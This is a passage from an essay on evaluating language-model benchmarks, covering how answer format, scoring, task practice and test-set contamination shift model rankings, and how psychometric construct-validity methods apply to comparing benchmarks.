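The table shows that presentation alone can change ρ by about 0.2 for some pairs and hardly at all for others. Because the protocol changes the labels, answer format and scoring together, the table cannot show which of them matters most.

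### Taking the options away

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They first trained a small model to choose among MMLU-Pro's options without seeing the questions. It was right 41% of the time, while guessing would give about 10% because most questions have ten options, so wrong options evidently tend to look different from right ones.

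They then gave 17 models questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, with and without the answer options. A second language model checked whether each free answer matched the reference answer, a method that agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. The researchers kept only questions that two annotators considered specific enough to have a single right answer without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

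Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and several models changed rank on both benchmarks. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that rose in the rankings, while WizardLM 2 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell. Chandak and colleagues find the commercial models' rise plausible because companies typically optimise them for conversation. The subject matter was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the new order.

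However, removing the answer options does not always change the ranking. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on 850 paired answers to news questions. The ranking was the same with and without options, regardless of which of three language models graded the free answers.

Results on single cases can be much less stable. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on six medical cases, each given as multiple choice and as free response, and 16 of the 42 pass-or-fail verdicts differed between the formats. Ten were passes only as free response and six were passes only as multiple choice, so neither format was clearly easier. One case about the neck accounted for six of the 16 changes, because one system passed it as multiple choice and all seven passed it as free response. The paper calls the format effect real because the confidence interval for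 the share of changed verdicts (25% to 53%) excludes zero. But some verdicts would probably change if a system answered twice in the same format, so the share that change on a repeat would be a better baseline than zero.

### Differences in scoring

The same benchmark can rank the same models differently in two studies when its scoring depends on how answers are formatted. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those in HELM for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both had tested. The average ρ was 0.74 on the ten benchmarks without formatting problems, but 0.25 on the other four, which required a free answer to match a label exactly. They attribute the lower agreement to differences in how the models formatted their answers, since HELM's prompts contained worked examples and their own did not. The averages are rough, because with three models and no ties each ρ can only be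 −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

Diddee and colleagues looked at scoring as one of several reasons tests of the same skill disagree. Their tool, BenchBrowser, searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites to find items that fit a description such as "solving puzzles". For skills that already had a dedicated benchmark, they ranked eight models on the retrieved items and compared that ranking with the benchmark's own. They used only skills whose retrieved items human annotators had rated at least partially relevant on average.

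The retrieved sets were often small, so some disagreement was bound to be noise. To allow for this, the researchers calculated two values of Kendall's τ, each averaged over 50 random draws:

- τ_gold compares the full dedicated benchmark with a random sample of its own items, about as large as the retrieved set.
- τ_ret compares the retrieved items with a random sample of the same size from the dedicated benchmark.

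The difference, τ_gold − τ_ret, is the disagreement that the small number of items does not explain. For example, if a sample of 50 items agrees with its own benchmark at 0.80 (τ_gold), but 50 retrieved items agree with such a sample at only 0.30 (τ_ret), the remaining 0.50 needs another explanation. The subtraction slightly overstates this disagreement, because τ_gold involves one small sample and τ_ret involves two. As a check, the researchers compared two small samples from the same benchmark, and for most tasks their agreement was close to τ_gold.

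For some skills, the retrieved items preserved the ranking almost as well as the benchmark's own items did. For others, the gap was large, and some rankings were partly reversed. The researchers read the items in the reversed cases and found three recurring causes:

| Skill | Dedicated benchmark | Retrieved items | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinduism | Multiple-choice questions about the religion | Passages to complete | Different format or scoring |
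| Solving puzzles | Questions about coloured objects in a row | A user's request for help with a crossword | Different idea of the skill |
| Writing programs | Short functions to write | A scenario about a coding interview | Recall versus application |

Scoring may also have contributed to the puzzle result. The crossword request comes from AlpacaEval, where a model succeeds if a judge prefers its reply to one from a fixed reference model. Good writing can help a model win that comparison, but it does not help in the same way on a puzzle question with a single right answer.

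Diddee and colleagues did not estimate how much of the disagreement came from scoring. Their design could not isolate the effect of scoring, because the items changed along with the scoring rule. They also searched for items using five descriptions of each skill and, for each model, used the description whose items gave that model its highest accuracy, so two models could be ranked on different items.

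Rescoring the same answers is a cleaner test of the effect of scoring. For the coding benchmarks GSO and SWE-fficiency, agreement between the model rankings rose under one benchmark's scoring rule and fell under the other's.

### Practice with the task

Some models have had more practice than others with the kind of task in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, a developer might add many school mathematics problems to the training data, which would raise the model's score on a mathematics benchmark even if none of the problems came from that benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this malpractice, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. Zhang's (2026) blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*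 compares the usual way of testing models to an exam for which some students happen to have taken a relevant course.

The proposed remedy is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 open models on each of 24 benchmarks. They trained each model further by going through a benchmark's training questions five times, then used a second set of questions to choose the best version and a third to test it. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

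The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks now ranked two models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, changed the most. Its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

| Benchmarks compared | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning |
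|---|---|---|
| Two science benchmarks (SciQ and PIQA) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Two medical benchmarks (MedMCQA and HeadQA) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Two mathematics benchmarks (MathQA and GSM8K) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Science with medicine | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Science with mathematics | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Many benchmarks, including most written by experts for a narrow field, have no training questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn what kind of response the task requires. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer earns the reward.

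They tried this on open models from five developers. The ρ between GSM8K, where models write their own answers, and MathQA, which is multiple choice, rose from 0.58 before the training to 0.91 after it. As a control, they compared GSM8K with GSM-plus-mini, which has similar questions in the same format. Those two rankings agreed closely both before and after the training.

GSM8K and MathQA are also the two mathematics benchmarks in the fine-tuning study, so we can compare the methods. Under the formulas for normally distributed scores, a rise in ρ from 0.58 to 0.91 corresponds to a rise in τ from 0.41 to 0.74. Fine-tuning raised τ from 0.55 to 0.84. The models differed, but τ rose by about the same amount.

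Practising on test questions, even without the answers, might raise a model's accuracy only on those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was nearly as high on the half the models had not practised on. The method was also more stable than fine-tuning. One model's accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four datasets they used for fine-tuning, but by less than one point depending on which question they chose for the first stage of reinforcement learning.

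The same training improved results on a test of medical diagnosis from patient records. MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. One solved case and a set of unanswered ones could hardly have taught it that much medicine, so it probably already knew more than its first score showed. Some models needed the first stage of training. Without it, one learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its responses.

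### What it means when the rankings agree

These results suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from models being unequally prepared for them. But agreement also rose between benchmarks in different subjects. With the six categories in the fine-tuning study weighted equally, the average τ rose from 0.61 to 0.79 within categories and from 0.56 to 0.75 between them. The advantage of sharing a subject was therefore about 0.05 before training and 0.04 after. The first principal component, a measure of general ability, explained 70% of the variance in scores before training and 86% after.

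So the higher agreement mostly shows that general ability determines more of the ranking once every model has had the same preparation. It is not evidence that two science benchmarks measure the same scientific knowledge. General ability is especially important here because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The study doesn't show whether the benchmarks would agree as closely on ten large models of similar ability.

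Fine-tuning may do more than give models equal practice. With up to 50,000 training questions per benchmark, a model could learn facts as well as the format, which could shrink real differences in knowledge between models. A small model that does not understand a task may also score close to chance before fine-tuning, so its rank would be mostly luck. Training would then raise agreement by reducing noise, even if no model had an unfair advantage.

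Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning does not simply create the agreement. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well each base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) predicted ordinary text. The ranking by this measure had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. Something already present in the models therefore predicts their later order, although it could be little more than size and the amount of earlier training.

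A more practical objection is that people use models as their developers released them. A chemist who asks a commercial model about a synthesis gains nothing from knowing how good it might be after further training, and may be unable to train it. Zhang and colleagues accept that models should be tested as released to judge whether they are ready to use, and recommend their own method for developers and for users who plan to adapt a model. They also argue that no benchmark matches a user's work exactly, so a ranking that holds on only one benchmark is a poor guide even for people who use models as released.

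Both points are right, and which one matters more depends on the task. If a model ranks high because it has practised sorting sentences into categories, that practice helps someone who needs sentences sorted but not someone who wants to know why an alloy cracks. A released model's score shows how well it does the benchmark's task, and the model may have had much less practice at the chemist's task.

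### Test questions in the training data

Practice on similar problems may make a model better at solving them. In contamination, the test items themselves enter the training data, and the model may only be able to repeat what it has memorised.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models for memorised items from 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set, 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It also copied a spelling mistake. None of the other three models reproduced any complete GPQA item.

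The researchers then marked every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This penalty is too harsh to measure ERNIE's ability, because the model might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. Under it, even a perfect programmer with the same leaked items could score no more than 3.7% on HumanEval. The items ERNIE did not reproduce are more informative. The published figures imply that it answered about 87% of those correctly on GSM8K, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. That gap is only about five or six points, but some of the remaining items may also have been in the training data, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

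When a model scores lower on altered tasks, the cause may be practice on similar tasks rather than test items leaking into the training data, and the drop doesn't necessarily change the ranking. The same paper tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the modified versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, so Kimi stayed ahead.

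Outsiders can rarely rule out contamination, because most developers don't publish figures on how much their training data overlap with test data, and nobody else has access to the training data (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Some of the ten models in the materials science comparison could have seen questions from ChemBench or labelled sentences from MatSci-NLP during training.

Contamination in only one model is unlikely to be the main cause, because a single model that moves many places in the ranking lowers ρ more than τ, and here ρ is not unusually low. Contamination could be a major cause only if it affected several models or added to other disagreements.

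## When is a rank correlation evidence about what a benchmark measures?

Format, scoring and practice can lower the correlation between two sound benchmarks or raise it between two poor ones. The correlation is therefore evidence about what two benchmarks measure only if we know roughly how strong it would be if they measured the same thing and how strong it would be if they did not.

Cronbach and Meehl worked out this kind of inference for psychological tests. They treat the claim that a test measures a construct as a small theory, to be judged by its predictions. In one of their examples, scores on a questionnaire have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as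 that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that fellow students rate high scorers as more tense, which fits the claim, and that the scores have almost nothing to do with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

A single correlation, such as the ρ of 0.31 between ChemBench's materials questions and MatSci-NLP, is not enough to choose between rival explanations, but several correlations together can narrow them down. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 16%, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at inventive problems in a laboratory, then at least 36% probably does reflect creativity. This puts the share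 that reflects creativity between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative, because the creativity test and the laboratory problems might also share something other than creativity.

### Two sciences, two formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. They argue that every test combines a trait (the construct) with a method (the format and scoring), and both affect the scores. If we measure only one trait or use only one method, we cannot separate the two effects. So they recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

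Here is such a table for materials science and biology, with invented numbers. Each science has a multiple-choice test and a test in which models label sentences from papers. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Materials, multiple choice | Biology, multiple choice | Materials, labelling | Biology, labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, multiple choice | (0.86) | | | |
| Biology, multiple choice | 0.62 | (0.84) | | |
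| Materials, labelling | 0.52 | 0.34 | (0.84) | |
| Biology, labelling | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 | (0.86) |

Campbell and Fiske give four rules for reading it. The first is that tests of the same science in different formats should correlate well above zero. Here they correlate at 0.52 and 0.48, which is evidence of convergent validity. The other three rules concern discriminant validity. One is that those two correlations should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither science nor format. They are, because the latter are only 0.36 and 0.34. Another is that they should be higher than the correlations between tests of different sciences in the same format. They are not, because the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.62 and the two labelling tests at 0.58. In this example, a model's rank on a materials test depends more on the format than on the science.

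The last rule is that the sciences should relate to one another in the same way in every format. If chemistry is closer to materials science than to biology in multiple choice, it should also be closer in labelling. Checking this takes at least three sciences.

Gu and colleagues' comparison of ChemBench's materials questions with MatSci-NLP fills only one cell of such a table, the one containing 0.52. Their ρ of 0.31 would be decent evidence of shared knowledge of materials science if materials questions and biology labelling correlated at 0.05, but no evidence if that correlation were 0.35. Their data allow a rough check of the third rule. ChemBench's materials questions correlated more strongly with MatSci-NLP than with two other multiple-choice tests, MedQA (0.01) and GPQA Diamond (0.21). But with ten models, the intervals around these values are more than 1.0 wide, and the study has no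 labelling test from another science.

What counts as format depends on the tester's purpose. Campbell and Fiske give the example of a tendency to agree with any statement, which is a nuisance in most questionnaires but is what a psychologist studying acquiescence wants to measure. Similarly, labelling sentences is part of the format for a user who wants to test knowledge of materials, but it is the skill being tested for a user who wants to search ten thousand papers for experiments.

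### Mechanical and electrical facts

Campbell and Fiske reprint a real table of this kind from tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with verbal and pictorial items.

| Pair of tests | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different format | 0.61, 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Different subject, same format | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.635 |
| Different subject, different format | 0.49, 0.45 | 0.47 |

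These tests also pass the second rule and fail the third. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation in scores, format for 21.5% and subject for only 11.5%. The averages give about the same figures. Tests that share neither format nor subject correlate at 0.47, which is 61% of the average reliability of 0.77. Sharing a format adds 0.165, or about 21% of the reliability, and sharing a subject adds 0.09, or about 12%.

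The general factor may represent real competence, such as workshop experience with both gears and circuits. But all four tests were multiple-choice and used the same kind of answer sheet, so it may also reflect motivation or skill at taking tests. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the 21.5% and 11.5% are both minimum estimates. The same doubt applies to a general factor in language models when most of the benchmarks share a format.

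Differences in reliability can also distort the comparison. The correlation for electrical facts (0.51) is lower than the one for mechanical facts (0.61), but the electrical tests were noisier. After correction for attenuation, the weakening of correlations by measurement noise, the values are 0.74 and 0.71, so there is no sign that the two formats agree less well about electrical knowledge. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of the method, includes a similar correction. It applies Campbell and Fiske's rules to correlations between underlying variables, using a statistical model to estimate each variable from several indicators.

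### Why two good tests can disagree

Campbell and Fiske say that two measures of a trait often show no relationship, and they offer three explanations. Both methods may be inadequate. One of them may measure something else, and high correlations with tests of other traits can hint at what that is. Or the trait may not be a single thing, so each test picks up a different tendency. They add that this last possibility may lead to a better concept of the trait and does not require abandoning a test.

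Cronbach and Meehl mention another case, in which a second attribute raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. Caution could do this if one test deducts points for wrong answers, which favors models that decline to answer when unsure, while the other gives no credit for declining. If knowledge explains 49% of the variance on each test and caution explains 25%, in opposite directions, the correlation is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. The tests correlate only weakly even though both are fairly good measures of knowledge. If caution explained 49% and knowledge 25%, the correlation would be −0.24. Such an effect might help explain why some of the correlations with ChemBench's materials questions were negative.

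A construct can also be a composite whose parts need not be correlated. Stress is a standard example. Losing a job, moving house and bereavement all add to it, but people who lose their jobs are not especially likely to be bereaved. A list of such events can be a sensible measure of the causes of stress even if the events are uncorrelated. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) defends measures of this type but acknowledges that the idea is controversial, since most measurement theory assumes that the construct affects the indicators and not the reverse.

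"Usefulness in a materials laboratory" might be such a composite. Suppose it consists of two equally important and uncorrelated parts, knowing how materials behave and extracting results from papers. Perfect tests of the two parts would have a correlation of 0 with each other, but each would have a correlation of 0.71 with usefulness. Their average would measure usefulness perfectly, so it would be a mistake to throw out one of the tests because they disagree.

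Tests of a composite construct should be judged by whether they cover all its important parts. But anyone can call a construct composite after seeing a low correlation, and "materials science is broad" would then excuse any disagreement, even one caused by a broken scorer. Calling the construct composite is much more convincing if the benchmark's makers list the parts beforehand, say which ones should correlate and report a score for each.

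### Why agreement can mislead

High agreement can also come from general ability, a shared format or an error that both scorers make. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.33 with subtests of mental alertness that used a different method. These results gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate ability, though the 0.28 alone might have passed for weak convergent validity.

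Qian and colleagues nevertheless treat agreement with other benchmarks as a mark of quality. They average each benchmark's Kendall's τ with the others in its group, and this average makes up 30% of its quality score. Another 30% depends on how widely the benchmark spreads the models out. The remaining 40% depends on how rarely a smaller model answers an item correctly when a larger model from the same family gets it wrong.

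There is a reasonable case for lowering a benchmark's quality score when it disagrees with others in its group. If one mathematics benchmark ranks model X above model Y and several others rank Y above X, the first is the natural one to check for a wrong answer key or a faulty scorer. The penalty is also mild. If a benchmark's average τ fell from 0.79, the highest in the study, to 0.22, the value for the materials science pair, its overall quality score would fall by only about 0.09. AIME 2024 agreed least with its group but still received the highest quality score of all 15 benchmarks, 0.79, because it did well on the other two measures.

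Benchmarks can rank models similarly because of something they share other than their subject. One of the groups combines graduate-level knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence, yet its emotional intelligence test had an average τ of 0.75 with the other four benchmarks. MATH-500 had an average τ of 0.70 with four other mathematics benchmarks. The models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so differences in general ability are the obvious explanation.

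The 40% component has a similar bias, because it assumes that larger models should do better on every item. Even a well-designed benchmark would lose points on both measures if it tested something that hardly improves with model size. SIQA, a test of social reasoning, scored only 0.23 on this component, and Qian and colleagues take that as a sign of problems in its design. They may be right, but SIQA could also score low if social reasoning improves slowly with model size.

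Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular. They respond by averaging over several widely used benchmarks and adding the two components that need no reference benchmark. Averaging protects against a defect in any single reference, but not against a weakness that all the references share. A new test without that weakness would look worse because it agreed less with them. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to inspect a benchmark, but if the benchmark passes inspection, low agreement is a poor reason to reject it.

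### Is validity about correlation at all?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) object to the emphasis on correlation. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

A ranking of language models by release date, newest first, would probably correlate quite well with their ranking on a chemistry benchmark, because newer models tend to know more chemistry. But knowing chemistry does not cause a model to have a later release date, so the date is not a measure of chemistry, however high the correlation. Conversely, a short test may measure chemistry and still correlate weakly with everything else because it is noisy or because the models hardly differ.

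The causal view is also stricter about composites. If usefulness in a laboratory is only the sum of several abilities, those abilities, not usefulness itself, cause the test results. An average score could still help someone choose a model, but it would summarize several abilities rather than measure one attribute.

Borsboom and colleagues' definition seems right as an account of what "measures" means, but it doesn't say how to find out whether an attribute causes the scores. Correlations can help with that. Campbell and Fiske's table is a crude way to separate causes, since it compares tests of different subjects in the same format and tests of the same subject in different formats. The definition also doesn't say how much of the variation in scores the attribute has to cause. Scores on almost any materials benchmark probably depend partly on knowledge of materials and partly on other things.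 Cronbach and Meehl thought the task was to estimate the degree of validity, and a user needs to know whether that degree is 10% or 80%.

Experiments are better evidence of causes than correlations are, and Cronbach and Meehl recommended them. In one of their examples, pupils are coached for a test. If coaching improves their schoolwork as well as their scores, the rise in scores supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure of it. The same check would work for models that have practised a benchmark's task. For example, researchers could train a model on labelled sentences about fuel cells and see whether it also gets better at finding experiments in papers on batteries, or improves only on the fuel cell benchmark.

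Such experiments are much easier with language models than with people. A researcher can give the same model the same question with and without the relevant facts, and always has an untouched copy for comparison. Kearns also suggests altering the parts of a network that seem responsible for an ability and checking whether the scores change.

### What benchmark makers report

Few benchmark papers contain the evidence that any of these approaches needs. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing.

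| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Although 78.2% of the benchmarks define what they measure, the reviewers judged that 47.8% of these definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks have a definition that most researchers would accept. They also found that 61.2% of benchmarks treat the ability they measure as a composite. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of such abilities separately.

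They also recommend testing any other skills that a benchmark requires. If a reasoning test depends on facts, testers should check whether the models know those facts. If it requires a strict answer format, testers should test the format alone and allow another try. For GSM8K, they suggest marking how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning each problem needs. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want people to be clearer when treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

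The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks published only in specialist scientific journals, where practice may be better or worse.

Psychologists invented these methods but do not always follow them either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are, because few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl advised.

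### A model that tries to quantify validity

Kearns tried to do this for language models. Ordinary factor analysis explains each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error. For language models, one of these apparent abilities may reflect little more than size. Kearns therefore included size in his statistical model, which he calls the structured capabilities model.

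The data are the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The calculation begins by stretching the scores, because a model near the maximum has little room to improve. If B is the share of correct answers and c is the share expected from guessing, the stretched score is essentially

log((B − c)/(1 − B)).

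On a task with two options, a rise from 75% to 90% counts as 1.4 units, while a rise from 90% to 98% counts as 1.8.

The model then has two layers:

stretched score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder.

A loading shows how strongly a task depends on an ability. The error term captures whatever is specific to one task, such as confusing wording, so that it does not count as ability. The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ. Kearns used a statistical test to set the number of abilities at five and used software to estimate all the loadings, weights and errors. The estimated loadings therefore determined which tasks belong together, and he interpreted the groups afterwards.

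In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, with reasoning and a feel for meaning, and with keeping track of several steps. He concludes that model size created the illusion of a dominant factor.

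Kearns's own comparisons do not support that conclusion very well. When he ran the analysis with stretched scores but without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the stretching split up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split. Size did improve the statistical model on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity. But when Kearns removed what size predicted from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the agreement between tasks has some other source.

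In the second test, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the scores of the weaker 80% of models on the missing task to predict those of the strongest 20%. The structured model had a smaller error than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Estimated abilities clearly predict new scores better than model size does, but it is uncertain whether the structured model is the best way to estimate them.

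As evidence of construct validity, the study also has the weakness that Campbell and Fiske warned about. All 19 tasks are multiple-choice, and a model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. If skill with that format helps on some tasks more than others, the analysis would count that skill as part of an ability. Kearns says that the data are observational and cannot show that the abilities cause the scores. The method could still be very useful on benchmarks that tested each of several sciences in several formats.

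### How to compare two benchmarks

Comparing two benchmarks in one science, such as ChemBench's materials questions and MatSci-NLP, could support a conclusion about validity if done roughly as follows.

1. Read the items. Two people trained in the field should independently note what a sample of items demands, such as recall, calculation or applying a labelling rule. They should read wrong answers as well. Cronbach and Meehl describe a navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two different abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. This step costs little and may explain a low correlation before anyone has calculated it. It is also the time to write down whether the construct is a composite, and of what.

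2. Estimate the reliability of each benchmark with a split-half check on the models to be compared, and check a sample of the automatic scores by hand.

3. Choose many varied models, from many developers and with a wide range of ability, and report the correlation for the strongest ones separately. Campbell and Fiske warn that an uneven range is especially harmful. If the models know about equally much science but differ greatly in how well they follow a format, format will look more important than it is.

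4. Report an interval that allows for the choice of items and for related models, and publish every model's score.

5. Add tests from other fields, including one that should have little to do with the science in question. If the two benchmarks agree better with each other than with these, that only distinguishes materials science from the fields in the comparison. As Campbell and Fiske point out, nobody can show that a trait differs from every other trait.

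6. Vary the format. Ask the same questions with and without answer options, and use each format in at least two sciences, which fills in the table of traits and methods.

7. Check both benchmarks against real scientific work. Materials scientists could bring problems from their own projects and rate the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, or a laboratory could test the predictions. Such ratings are fallible too. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted the thermometer more. But without some outside check, two benchmarks can only confirm or contradict each other.

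The last step can also change what a low correlation between two benchmarks means for a user. Suppose each benchmark has a correlation of 0.50 with models' laboratory performance. If the benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.90, combining them raises the correlation with laboratory performance only to 0.51. If they correlate at 0.31, combining them raises it to 0.62, because each contains information that the other lacks.
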